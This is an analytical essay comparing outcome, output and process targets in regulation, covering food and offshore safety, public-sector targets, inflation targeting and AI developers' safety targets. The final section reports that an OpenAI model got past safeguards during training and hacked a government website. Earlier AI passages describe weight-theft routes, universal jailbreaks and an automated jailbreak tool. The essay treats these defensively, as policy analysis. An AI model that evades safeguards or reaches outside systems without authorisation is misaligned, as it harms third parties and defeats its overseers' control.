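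Ordinary accidents are much more common than disasters, but counting them may be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. On an oil platform, measures that prevent workers' injuries may have little effect on the risk of an explosion. Norway's offshore regulator instead collects reports of events that could lead to a disaster, such as gas leaks and losses of well control, and combines them into an index. The index suggests that the likelihood of a major accident fell by about half in a decade. Major accidents are too rare to confirm that figure, and nobody knows how much of any fall came from Norway's management-based rules. The National Academies consider such data useful for monitoring, but warn that the data may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as an enforceable target.

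How well a management-based rule works also depends on who enforces it. Britain and Norway make offshore operators show in advance that their safety plans are sound. Their regulators employ engineers and other specialists who review the plans and then spend days on the platforms watching people work. The two regulators together oversee fewer than 500 facilities. The American regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and it requires operators to hire outside auditors. The audits help its small staff cover more facilities, but the auditors have a reason to be lenient because the operator chooses and pays them.

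Coglianese and Lazer's scheme treats differences between firms as a reason to use management-based rules, but some firms may lack the staff to comply with such rules. Large pipeline companies like the flexibility and have the staff to analyse their own risks. When the regulator extended the planning requirement to local gas networks, the change affected hundreds of small utilities. Many complained that they had too few engineers to comply, and they preferred to be told what to do. The regulator has since helped develop software that guides small operators through writing a plan.

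### Plans for safer food

Management-based rules have been tested most widely in food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, but neither method reveals bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and one clean sample is weak evidence about a batch in which contamination varies. Food processors also differ greatly from one another. Coglianese and Lazer consider management-based rules suited to this combination of hard-to-measure results and varied firms.

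In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant first lists what could contaminate the food at each stage of production. It then identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It monitors those limits, corrects the process when a reading falls outside them, and keeps records that inspectors can read.

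Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* was about 10% to 60% less common in the department's meat samples than before HACCP, depending on the product. The combined rate of illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group. The department also introduced limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* in samples alongside HACCP, so these performance-based limits may explain some of the improvement.

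A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's authority, because they partly measured bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant. The ruling concerned the department's legal powers, but supporters of the strict controllability rule object to outcome targets in general for the same reason.

Many plants had inadequate plans. When the department examined 47 plants closely in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. Its inspectors were present at every plant but could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. If those 47 plants were typical, contamination fell even though most plans were defective, so either a poor plan is much better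 than none or something other than the plans caused much of the improvement.

The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40% fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997 as a positive sign for rules that require chemical plants to analyse their hazards. However, the first of those rules dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

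Massachusetts adopted a purer form of management-based rule in a 1989 law, summarised in TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*. Firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their use, plan every two years how to reduce it, and pay a fee that funds training and technical help. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firm does not have to carry it out. The law relies on firms finding changes that save them money, as in the second row of the table of incentives above.

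In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. This does not show how much the projects achieved or how many would have happened anyway. The state partly credited the law with a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in emissions. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states that had no comparable programmes.

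A comparison across states provides better evidence. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in the 14 states that adopted planning laws of this kind in the 1990s with plants in states that did not. Among just over 31,000 plants, those under a planning law reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. The National Academies put the effect at about 30%, after allowing for other factors, and in 2018 knew of no other study that could support a causal link between management-based rules and better results. The comparison cannot fully rule out that states with such laws may also push firms to pollute less in other ways. Pounds of chemicals released are a surrogate outcome, since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another.

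After six years, plants in the states with planning laws no longer showed statistically significant improvements. This is what one would expect if the laws work by making managers notice savings they had overlooked, because a firm makes the cheap improvements first. By the third or fourth plan, most of the remaining options are safeguards that cost the firm more than they save it, and a law that enforces only planning gives it no reason to adopt them.

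Other researchers disagree about how much the laws achieved. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compares state programmes that began at different times and reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed the certified planners in Massachusetts for *Low Hanging Fruit* and emphasise how limited the changes were. These findings are compatible if many firms made modest changes but few altered their manufacturing methods. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) conclude that such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

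### New Zealand's leaky buildings

These modest results look better beside a well-known failure of performance-based rules. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. The government wanted more innovation and efficiency in construction. Builders then built thousands of homes that leaked. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PriceWaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the liability at NZ$11.3 billion, and other experts have suggested about twice that.

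The political scientist Peter May studied the failure in 2003. According to the National Academies' summary, he found that enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that regulators had difficulty ensuring that buildings met them. Enforcement is also difficult because inspectors see a house when it is new, and a badly sealed wall can take years to show damage. So by Coglianese and Lazer's first question, weathertightness was a poor candidate for a rule about results, unless the government could find a test that predicted leaks.

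Other safeguards did not make up for this. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* says that the local authorities applying the code provided weak feedback, and that insurance and liability law had limited ability to identify and price the main causes of leaks. It distinguishes risk, which people can assess, from uncertainty about what would happen under the new system, and argues that the government had no effective process for managing that uncertainty.

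The case is weaker evidence against performance-based rules in general. Don Hunn, a former State Services Commissioner, wrote in an official investigation that the 1991 Building Act was a product of the laissez-faire philosophy of its time (extracts published by Laxon in the New Zealand Herald). New Zealand was therefore moving towards lighter regulation while also changing the type of rule, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated using its experience alone. Zuccollo and Hensen dispute the usual conclusion that the performance-based law was to blame. But the failure does show the danger of letting firms choose their means before anyone can reliably check the results.

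### Whether regulators end up checking paperwork

Critics say management-based rules produce documents instead of safety. Some people in the offshore industry call it "pencil-whipping" when a company extensively documents a management system that has little to do with how its people work. American inspections of fish processors in the first years of HACCP show how this can go unnoticed. Inspectors came once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so they could review only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had no compliant plan.

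Firms can also use their knowledge against the regulator. Regulators let a firm write its own plan mainly because it understands hazards that no one else does, but those hazards are also the easiest for it to leave out. A study of hazardous chemicals found that some smaller firms stored chemicals elsewhere to fall below the quantity that required a plan. Some of that storage was unsafe, so the rule made the danger worse.

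Defenders reply that regulators can check more than the documents, as British and Norwegian offshore inspectors do when they watch crews at work. This is expensive, and it is easier with a few hundred platforms than with the more than 25,000 American workplaces covered by the chemical safety rule. Coglianese and Lazer add that an imperfect management-based rule can still be worth having where regulators can neither prescribe a remedy nor measure the result. If a regulator abandoned hazard plans for fish because many were poor, it would still need another way to find contamination that inspectors cannot see.

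Planning rules can also produce knowledge that a regulator lacks. In *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, Nash considers the law as a model for regulating nanomaterials, whose health risks are uncertain. She argues that when definitive information about a risk is missing, a strategy that generates information and makes managers think about hazards is worth considering. But Massachusetts treats firms' plans as proprietary, so the public cannot see what a firm found or which improvements it decided not to make.

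## Targets that public bodies set for themselves

Governments face the same choice when they set targets for their own departments. Ministers can monitor a department more easily than a regulator can monitor a chemical firm, and they can usually have the department's head replaced. But a department often has less control over unemployment or crime than a firm has over its leaks. New Zealand and Britain dealt with this problem in nearly opposite ways.

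### Managers for outputs, ministers for outcomes

Until the late 1980s, New Zealand judged its officials mainly on whether they followed written rules. *The core elements of New Zealand's public sector management model* (Ayto, 2001) lists some of the controls: department heads had permanent tenure, manuals of instructions covered daily management, and the Treasury itself made at least 95% of government payments.

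The reformers wanted managers to choose their own inputs and, in return, to answer for results. Treasury officials thought it impractical to hold managers accountable for outcomes, because managers control few of the causes, the effect of each cause is hard to isolate, and the effects may take years to appear. So each department's chief executive answered for outputs, and ministers answered for outcomes. Ministers acted as buyers, agreeing with the department on the quantity, quality and price of its outputs for the year, and the department's annual report showed whether it had delivered them. Policy advisers were supposed to work out which outputs would lead to which outcomes.

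The government later asked Allen Schick, an American scholar of public administration, to review the system. His review, *The Spirit of Reform* (Schick, 1996), found that the state had become more efficient, productive and responsive. Schick explained that New Zealand used outputs because they gave a reliable basis for accountability, "not because they are the most important indicator of government performance". Anyone could compare what a department had promised with what it delivered, and a chief executive who fell short could not blame the economy.

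Schick also found that this clarity had drawbacks. He wrote that some matters were sometimes neglected in New Zealand because managers knew exactly what they were responsible for, whereas in other countries this happens because managers are unsure. A detailed list of outputs encouraged some chief executives to treat anything not on the list as someone else's job. The system also gave little weight to whether a department was keeping the staff and skills it would need in five years, since those were not outputs that a minister bought that year. The number of headings under which Parliament voted money grew from 56 in 1988/89 to 774 three years later, which brought back some of the rigidity that the reformers had wanted to remove.

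Schick had another objection to making ministers accountable for outcomes. Politicians who expect blame for conditions they only partly control will define those conditions vaguely, so that nobody can measure progress. He preferred to treat outcomes as indicators of direction. If infant mortality rises, a government should look for the reason and perhaps change what it asks departments to do, even if it did not cause the rise.

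That requires someone to look at the outcome, and five years later an official review found that often no one did. The Advisory Group on the Review of the Centre (2001) praised the freedom that output accountability gave managers, but reported a lack of information on outcomes and on whether departments' work affected them. It also found that having so many separate agencies made it unclear who was responsible for problems that crossed their boundaries. Petrie and Webber (2001), in *Review of Evidence on Broad Outcome of Public Sector Management Regime*, likewise found that departments produced outputs more efficiently and that the main weakness was in delivering outcomes.

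The New Zealand government tried several times to add outcomes to the system. *Results* (2011), a draft paper by the Secretariat for State Sector Reform, attributed the disappointing results largely to the fact that each department kept its own budget and its own line of accountability to its minister. It found that there were still "issues that no one is responsible for", and gave youth unemployment as an example of a problem that no single agency could solve. These reviews rest mostly on interviews, case studies and the judgement of insiders. They agree about what was missing, but they cannot show how much better outcomes would have been if someone had been responsible for them.

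### Britain's Public Service Agreements

HM Treasury's *Public Services for the Future* (1998) contained the British government's first Public Service Agreements, which set out what each department would achieve over three years in return for its budget. They included about 600 targets of every kind. The Health Foundation notes that the health targets included cutting hospital waiting lists by 100,000 and reducing cancer deaths among people under 65. A health service can cut a waiting list within one parliamentary term by treating more patients, but cancer deaths also depend on how much people smoked over previous decades.

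Later rounds had fewer targets, and a larger share of them concerned outcomes. The government set about 160 targets in 2000, 130 in 2002 and 110 in 2004. The National Audit Office classed fewer than one in six of the 1998 targets as outcome targets, compared with about two-thirds of those set in 2000. From 2001 a Delivery Unit reporting to the prime minister, Tony Blair, concentrated on 17 agreements in four departments, according to Civil Service World's *Special delivery*.

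From April 2008 the government replaced the departmental agreements with 30 cross-departmental agreements on goals such as raising productivity or improving the population's skills. Each had a lead minister, a senior official in charge, and a board on which the contributing departments sat. This addressed New Zealand's problem because it made someone responsible for each outcome, even where several departments affected it.

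An outcome target can push a department to look beyond its own work, as Behn hoped. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *UK Public Service Agreements* describes a Home Office target to cut vehicle crime by 30% between 1998 and 2004. The target led the Home Office to work with car manufacturers on better security, whereas a target for arrests would have kept its attention on the police. Vehicle crime fell by roughly the amount intended, but the target can't explain the whole fall, because vehicle crime was already falling before the target was set and European rules required new cars to have immobilisers from 1998.

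The child poverty target shows how an outcome measure can improve for reasons other than real progress. The government promised to halve the number of children in households with less than 60% of median income, from 3.4 million in 1998–99 to 1.7 million in 2010–11. The Treasury and the Department for Work and Pensions shared the target and could affect the result directly through the benefits and tax credits they set. The number fell by about a third, to 2.3 million. However, about 300,000 of that fall came in the last year, when median income dropped after the recession and lowered the poverty line, so many of those children were no better off than before.

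The Institute for Government's *Performance art*, a study with over 100 interviews, concluded that the 2008 changes had improved performance management, partly by reducing micromanagement. But the researchers finished in November 2008, seven months after the new agreements began, too early to tell whether outcomes had improved.

The coalition government that took office in May 2010 abolished the Public Service Agreements within weeks. Its ministers considered them top-down and bureaucratic, and the gaming of English health targets had damaged the reputation of targets in general. The new departmental plans listed actions with dates, which ministers could control, and published outcome indicators without setting targets for them. This was close to New Zealand's original division.

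### New Zealand's shared targets

New Zealand meanwhile tried shared outcomes. In 2012 its ministers chose ten problems that crossed agency boundaries, set a five-year target for each and reported progress every six months. Scott and Boyd (2017), in *Interagency Performance Targets*, report that officials looked for *intermediate outcomes* to measure, which lie between an agency's output and the final effect. For early education, the output was more places, the intermediate outcome was the share of children attending, and the final outcome was their schooling and work as adults. In Scott and Boyd's experience, managers could learn most from a measure that responded to their actions within six months.

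The government had difficulty deciding whom to hold responsible for a shared target. It first named a lead chief executive for each group of targets, and the other chief executives became less committed. By 2014 the State Services Commission was appraising each chief executive's contribution, but it could see only how cooperative they seemed. By 2016 all the chief executives in a group shared the same reward or penalty. Scott and Boyd admit that this is unfair, because it rewards people who did little and penalises some who did a lot, but they believe it worked best, especially in groups of two or three agencies.

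They report dramatic improvements on all ten problems. For example, the number of unvaccinated infants fell by two-thirds, and cases of rheumatic fever, a disease that put fewer than 200 children a year in hospital, fell by half. Their evidence is limited because Boyd worked for the State Services Commission, they compared results with earlier years rather than with places that had no target, and ministers chose problems partly because the agencies already worked well together. Rheumatic fever later climbed back towards its earlier level.

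A new government dropped the targets in 2018, and its successor introduced nine different ones in 2024. Rajala and colleagues observe that parties often want different outcomes, which makes outcome targets harder to agree on than output targets. This disagreement also makes outcome targets easy to abandon after an election, often before the slower effects could have appeared.

### Friedman's argument and the central bank

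Monetary policy is the hardest case for the rule that a public body should answer only for what it controls. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate or influences the quantity of money. The public cares about prices and jobs, which also depend on harvests, wars, wages and taxes.

Milton Friedman, in *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968), argued that a central bank should "guide itself by magnitudes that it can control". He compared the exchange rate, the price level and the quantity of money as guides. He agreed that the price level mattered most in its own right. But a central bank affects prices less directly and more slowly than it affects the quantity of money, and nobody could predict the size or timing of the effect on prices well. A bank that reacted to each month's prices would often act too late and too strongly, and would itself cause instability. Friedman therefore wanted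 central banks to increase the quantity of money at a steady rate, though he allowed that the answer might change as economists learned more. His reasons were nearly the same as those the New Zealand Treasury later gave for outputs.

Governments moved from targeting the money supply to targeting inflation because the money supply stopped predicting inflation once they used it as a target. That failure led to Goodhart's law. In 1989, New Zealand's Parliament wrote the output system into the Public Finance Act and passed another law that made the governor of the central bank responsible for price stability. The first agreement under the second law set an inflation target of 0% to 2%, and the governor could lose the job for missing it. Canada adopted an inflation target in 1991 and Britain in 1992, and dozens of countries have followed.

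Inflation suits an outcome target better than most social problems do. The central bank has a powerful tool, and over several years no other body has more influence on the result. A separate statistics agency publishes the figure every month or quarter. Even so, judging a bank on each month's inflation would largely mean judging it on luck. Central banks and governments made the target workable with four devices that other public bodies could copy.

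A central bank's inflation target usually has a range. Suppose that, even with the best policy, unforeseeable events make inflation vary around its target with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A bank allowed to be one point off in either direction would then miss in about a third of all years through no fault of its own. Allowing two points would cut that to about 5%. But a wide range also protects a careless bank. If its policy left inflation a point too high on average, it would be outside the narrow range about half the time, but outside the wide one only 16% of the time. The width of the range should therefore depend on how large the unavoidable errors are.

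A target's horizon should match the time the work takes. A change in interest rates has most of its effect on inflation after one to two years, so the bank targets inflation that far ahead rather than this month's figure. Since 2002, New Zealand's agreement has set a target of 1% to 3% inflation on average over the medium term. Banks publish forecasts because waiting two years to learn whether today's decision was right would be slow. Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist, pointed out in *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1997) that the bank's own forecast can serve as an intermediate target, because the bank controls it better than it controls inflation and can see it sooner. The forecast is a surrogate outcome, and its reliability depends on the model used to produce it.

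New Zealand's early agreements also listed exceptions for shocks, including changes in sales tax, large changes in import and export prices, and natural disasters. Listing the exceptions in advance makes it harder for an agency to excuse a bad year by finding some other outside cause afterwards.

The last device is a published explanation. If British inflation is more than one percentage point away from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it and how long inflation will take to return to target. A miss leads to an examination of the Bank's conduct rather than an automatic penalty, much like Holmström's arrangement in which a principal investigates only after a bad result.

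British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after energy prices soared. The governor of the Bank of England wrote repeated letters of explanation and kept his job. The Bank then commissioned a review of its forecasting from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. He reported in 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had been about as inaccurate as those of other central banks, but that some of its software was seriously out of date. Nobody could have separated the effects of bad luck from those of bad software using the inflation figure alone. The episode also shows the danger of a lenient system, in which an agency that only has to explain its failures can continue that way for years.

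It is not certain that inflation targets reduce inflation, despite their popularity. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2005), Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the seven, but it had started higher there. After adjusting for that difference, Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit. Inflation targeting is therefore better evidence that a public body can operate under an outcome target than that the target improves the outcome.

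Other agencies would have to adapt the devices to their own data. For road deaths, averaging over a longer period would help most. In the earlier example of a country with 300 deaths a year, a three-year average would cut the standard deviation due to chance from about 17 to 10, making a saving of 18 lives a year fairly easy to see. Police could agree in advance on how to adjust for traffic and fuel prices, and publish an explanation if the average fell outside its range.

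### Obligations of conduct and of result

Lawyers draw a similar distinction, which French jurists developed for contracts. Under an *obligation of result*, a party must achieve a stated result, and failure is a breach unless the party has a recognised excuse. Under an *obligation of conduct*, it must make a proper effort. A carrier who promises to deliver a parcel usually has an obligation of result, while a doctor normally promises competent treatment, not a cure.

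In a 2007 judgment between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not succeed in preventing genocide, but must use all the means reasonably available to it. The more influence it has over the people likely to commit genocide, the more it must do. The Court found that Serbia had breached this duty over the massacre at Srebrenica, without having to decide whether proper efforts would have averted the killings. It awarded no compensation for the breach because nobody had shown that they would have.

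In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice identified both obligations of conduct and obligations of result. No state controls the world's temperature, and most control only a small share of emissions. The Paris Agreement requires each party to prepare, submit and maintain successive national plans for limiting its emissions, and the Court treated this as an obligation of result. Because a government controls whether it submits a plan, failing to submit one is a breach.

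The Court treated carrying out the plan as an obligation of conduct. A state must take domestic measures with the aim of meeting its plan and must act with due diligence, meaning the effort that a responsible government in its position would make. A state that does this is not in breach merely because its emissions exceed the plan. The Court also found a duty of conduct outside the treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate. It described the standard of diligence as stringent, and more capable states must do more to meet it.

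The Court required each state's plan to reflect its highest possible ambition, and the plans together to be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so a state cannot satisfy the treaty by filing just any plan. Each state's conduct is therefore judged against the outcome, even though no single state is responsible for achieving it. The weaknesses are that judges must decide what a diligent state would have done, which is harder than measuring temperature, and that advisory opinions do not bind states.

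*Moving from Outputs to Outcomes* (Perrin, 2006) summarises a meeting of officials from 12 countries. Many of those countries do not always hold public managers accountable for achieving larger outcomes, but they do expect managers to work out how their activities should contribute to them, taking account of outside causes and the work of other agencies.

### A test for choosing the target

A public body considering an outcome target can ask whether it can change the result, whether it can do so within the period on which others will judge it, and whether the change would be large enough to detect. It can also ask whether someone else will be responsible for the outcome if it sets a target for its own work instead.

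New Zealand's government wants to reduce the number of people on Jobseeker Support, the unemployment benefit, from 190,000 to 140,000. *Target Quarterly Report Summary and Fact Sheets* (2026), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, shows that the number had instead risen to 218,500 by June 2026. In the latest quarter, 1,400 more people left the benefit for work than in the same quarter a year earlier, yet the total still grew by 3,300. The agency that runs the benefit may be doing its job well in a weak economy, or more people may be leaving because more are on the benefit. The total is a poor measure of the agency's work because employers and the economy can affect it much more than the agency can.

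The government seems to have enough control to meet its emergency housing target, because it decides who qualifies. The number of households in emergency housing fell from 3,141 to 459, well beyond the target of a 75% cut. But the government tightened the rules in 2024, and each family it turns away lowers the count whether or not that family finds a home. The count is therefore close to an output, while the outcome to watch is homelessness. A public body that can easily change a number should check that it still reflects what people care about.

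The government's target for violent crime is 20,000 fewer victims, a reduction from 185,000 to 165,000, measured by a survey of about 8,000 people. In a simple random sample of that size, drawn from about 4.2 million people aged 15 and over, the 95% margin of error for the change between two surveys would be about 26,000. The survey could therefore miss a real fall of 20,000, or show one when nothing had changed. DPMC's *20,000 fewer people are victims of an assault, robbery or sexual assault* (2026) warns that the survey's margins of error are high, and the Otago Daily Times' *Four govt targets still at risk of not being met* reports that officials said the data were better suited to showing long-term trends.

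The published estimates have changed sharply over short periods. The Spinoff's *The Beehive is lauding a big drop in violent crime* (2025) reports 215,000 victims for the year to June 2024, 191,000 for the year to October and 157,000 for the year to February 2025. The last two periods share eight months. If each month contributed about equally, the drop between them would require violence in the four newest months to be less than half its level in the four months they replaced. By May 2026 the estimate was about 147,600, some 37,000 below the target's starting figure. That fall exceeds the simple margin of error, which suggests it is real, but allowing for the survey's more complicated design could make the margin nearly as large as the fall. A larger sample or an average over several years would make the target usable.

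If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the body should usually set a target for its own outputs or process. A public institute that tests AI models can promise to complete its tests but often cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The fourth question then matters most. Whoever is responsible for an outcome has to collect data on it, explain the data in public and have the power to change what the agencies are asked to do. New Zealand's ministers were formally responsible for outcomes in the 1990s, but without good data they could hardly explain the results or redirect the agencies.

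Sharing an outcome also does not guarantee that anyone takes responsibility for it. Scott and Boyd found that commitment seemed to weaken as groups grew beyond two or three agencies. If Britain misses its shared road safety target in 2035, each partner will be able to blame the others unless the Department for Transport has agreed to answer for the result.

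## Which AI safety results developers control and which governments control

A *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has more control over some safety results than a police force has over road deaths. It decides who may use a model and what the model can access, and it can switch the model off. A government usually has to act through the company. But some harm happens only after the company no longer controls the model, and some depends on what rival companies do.

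| Result | What a developer can do | What a government can do | Who has more control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Restrict access, isolate storage, test its defences | Warn of attacks, punish thieves | The developer against criminals; neither alone against hostile states |
| Misuse through the developer's own service | Block requests, ban users | Prosecute users, restrict dangerous materials | The developer |
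| Harmful actions by a model inside the company | Limit the model's permissions, watch it, stop it | Test models, require reports of incidents | The developer |
| Misuse of a model released for anyone to download | Decide whether to release it, filter its training data | Restrict releases, strengthen defences | The developer before release; nobody has much afterwards |
| Harm through other companies' products | Set terms, cut off customers | Regulate the businesses that use AI | Governments and those businesses |
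| Total risk across the industry | Reduce its own share | Set rules for every developer in its territory | Governments, mainly by acting together |

### Theft of a model's weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that encode its abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The American research organisation RAND studied how to prevent such theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, a leading model of the time. Because running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so, a thief avoids nearly all the expense.

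RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and defined five security levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, outside reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
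| SL3 | Criminal gangs and the company's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, continual intrusion tests, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, staged attempts to extract the weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

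One of these measures limits how fast data can leave the system that stores a model's weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly twelve days to extract each terabyte, which would give the security team time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are effective and whether they would interfere with legitimate use.

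A target of "SL4" can mean either a list of controls, which is an output the developer can deliver, or protection against a class of attacker, which is much closer to an outcome. RAND describes its lists as estimated minimum requirements, and its experts disagreed more at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company could therefore install every SL4 control on time and still lose its weights to the attackers SL4 is supposed to stop.

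Here is what a developer's targets could look like, with invented figures:

| Kind | Target | Developer's control | Who can see the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Spend $200 million on security this year | Complete | Anyone who can audit the accounts | Whether the money went to the weakest point |
| Process | Hold four intrusion tests a year | Almost complete | An auditor, easily | Whether the tests were hard and anyone fixed the flaws |
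| Output | Have all SL3 controls in place by June | High | An auditor with access; publishing details would help thieves | Whether the controls stop real attackers |
| Surrogate outcome | Hired intruders reach the weights in under 5% of attempts | Fairly high | The company and the intruders | Attackers with methods the intruders lack |
| Outcome | No theft | High against criminals, lower against states | Sometimes only the thief | Thefts that nobody detects |

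The budget is the weakest of these targets. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another. Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of getting in by bribing an employee and a 1% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the company spends its whole budget on removing the flaw, the thief's overall chance of getting in falls only from 20.8% to 20%.

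The success rate of hired intruders is much more informative, but measuring it takes many attempts. Twenty failures in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a true success rate above about 14%. Showing that the rate is under 5% would take about 60 failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to those intruders, who do not extort employees and are unlikely to have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, as some states do. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends giving the test team access to the system's design and code, which makes up for part of the difference.

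People care about "no theft", but it is the hardest target to check. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose two developers each face ten serious attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success against a careless developer and a 1% chance against a careful one, so the careless developer has about a 40% chance of losing its weights that year and the careful one about 10%. But the careful developer has better monitoring and notices nine thefts in ten, while the careless one notices one in ten. The careful developer would then report a theft in nearly 9% of years and the careless one in 4%, so a penalty for known thefts would fall on the careful developer about twice as often.

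A developer with a target of no theft therefore needs a second target for detection, such as the share of staged thefts that its monitors catch.

A government's targets for the same result would look like this:

| Kind | Target | Government's control | Who can see the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Fund a team that helps developers with security | Complete | Everyone | Whether the team is any use |
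| Process | Pass on urgent warnings within 24 hours | High | Officials and the developers warned | Whether the warnings are right |
| Output | Inspect every frontier developer twice a year | High with a legal right of entry, otherwise up to the developer | Everyone can see the count | Whether developers fix what inspectors find |
| Output | Share intelligence about planned thefts | High, if the agencies have any | Mostly officials | Whether it told the developer anything new |
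| Outcome | No thefts nationwide | Low | Intelligence agencies, in part | Thefts that nobody detects |

The national count of weight thefts would be almost useless for judging inspectors. A country with five frontier developers, each with a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, would average one theft every two years. If inspectors halved that risk, it would take decades to detect the change in the count.

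Still, only governments can use spies to try to learn of an operation before it starts, or retaliate against the state behind it. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. Developers may be well short of SL5. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that nobody states this publicly.

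A sensible division would hold developers responsible for any theft by criminals or their own staff. For theft by hostile states, developers would be responsible for their controls and test results, and governments would be responsible for the warnings they give.

### Why a developer's targets can sit further along the chain

A developer reduces the risk of theft directly by fixing a flaw, but an inspector who finds a flaw reduces the risk only if the developer then fixes it. If inspectors find 60% of serious flaws and developers properly fix 70% of those, inspection removes 42% of serious flaws, even though the inspectors have done their job well.

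The linear contract divides the noise variance by the square of effort's effect on the outcome, so a variance of 1 for the developer becomes 1/0.42², or about 5.7, for the inspectors. With r = 1, the best weight on the outcome falls from 0.5 for the developer to about 0.15 for the inspectors.

Developers also have more information than governments. They hold the records of what users ask and what models do, and they can change a safeguard and test it again within days. This makes surrogate outcomes practical for developers but seldom for governments, which may see a model only for a short test before release. Developers have a much smaller advantage when results depend on determined opponents, rival companies or how the model reacts to being tested.

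### Misuse through the developer's own service

Every request to a developer's service passes through computers that the developer controls. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add *classifiers* (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and ban users. But the eventual harm is a poor target, because biological attacks are extremely rare and an attacker might have used another company's model or none at all.

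A better target is how long skilled testers need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that defeats a model's safeguards for almost any request. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models. According to Computer Weekly, its testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

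That number depends on the attackers as well as the developer. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attackers have such a tool, a safeguard can become much easier to beat even though the developer has not weakened it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refuses to guarantee results partly for this reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a standard for preventing people with basic technical training from using Anthropic's models to make known types of chemical and biological weapons. The company expects to keep meeting that standard but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

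Another of Anthropic's goals handles this problem better. The company wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. New attack methods help both groups, so comparing the groups removes some of the noise, much as comparing neighbouring police districts removes the effect of weather. But a company could also meet such a goal by offering rewards too small to attract good outsiders.

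### Harmful actions inside the company, and models that recognise tests

A developer has the most control over what a model does on the developer's own computers, because it sets the model's permissions and can record everything the model does. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. Such a developer could reasonably accept an outcome target, such as zero cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorisation.

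Such a target could be missed. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The incident became known in September 2026.

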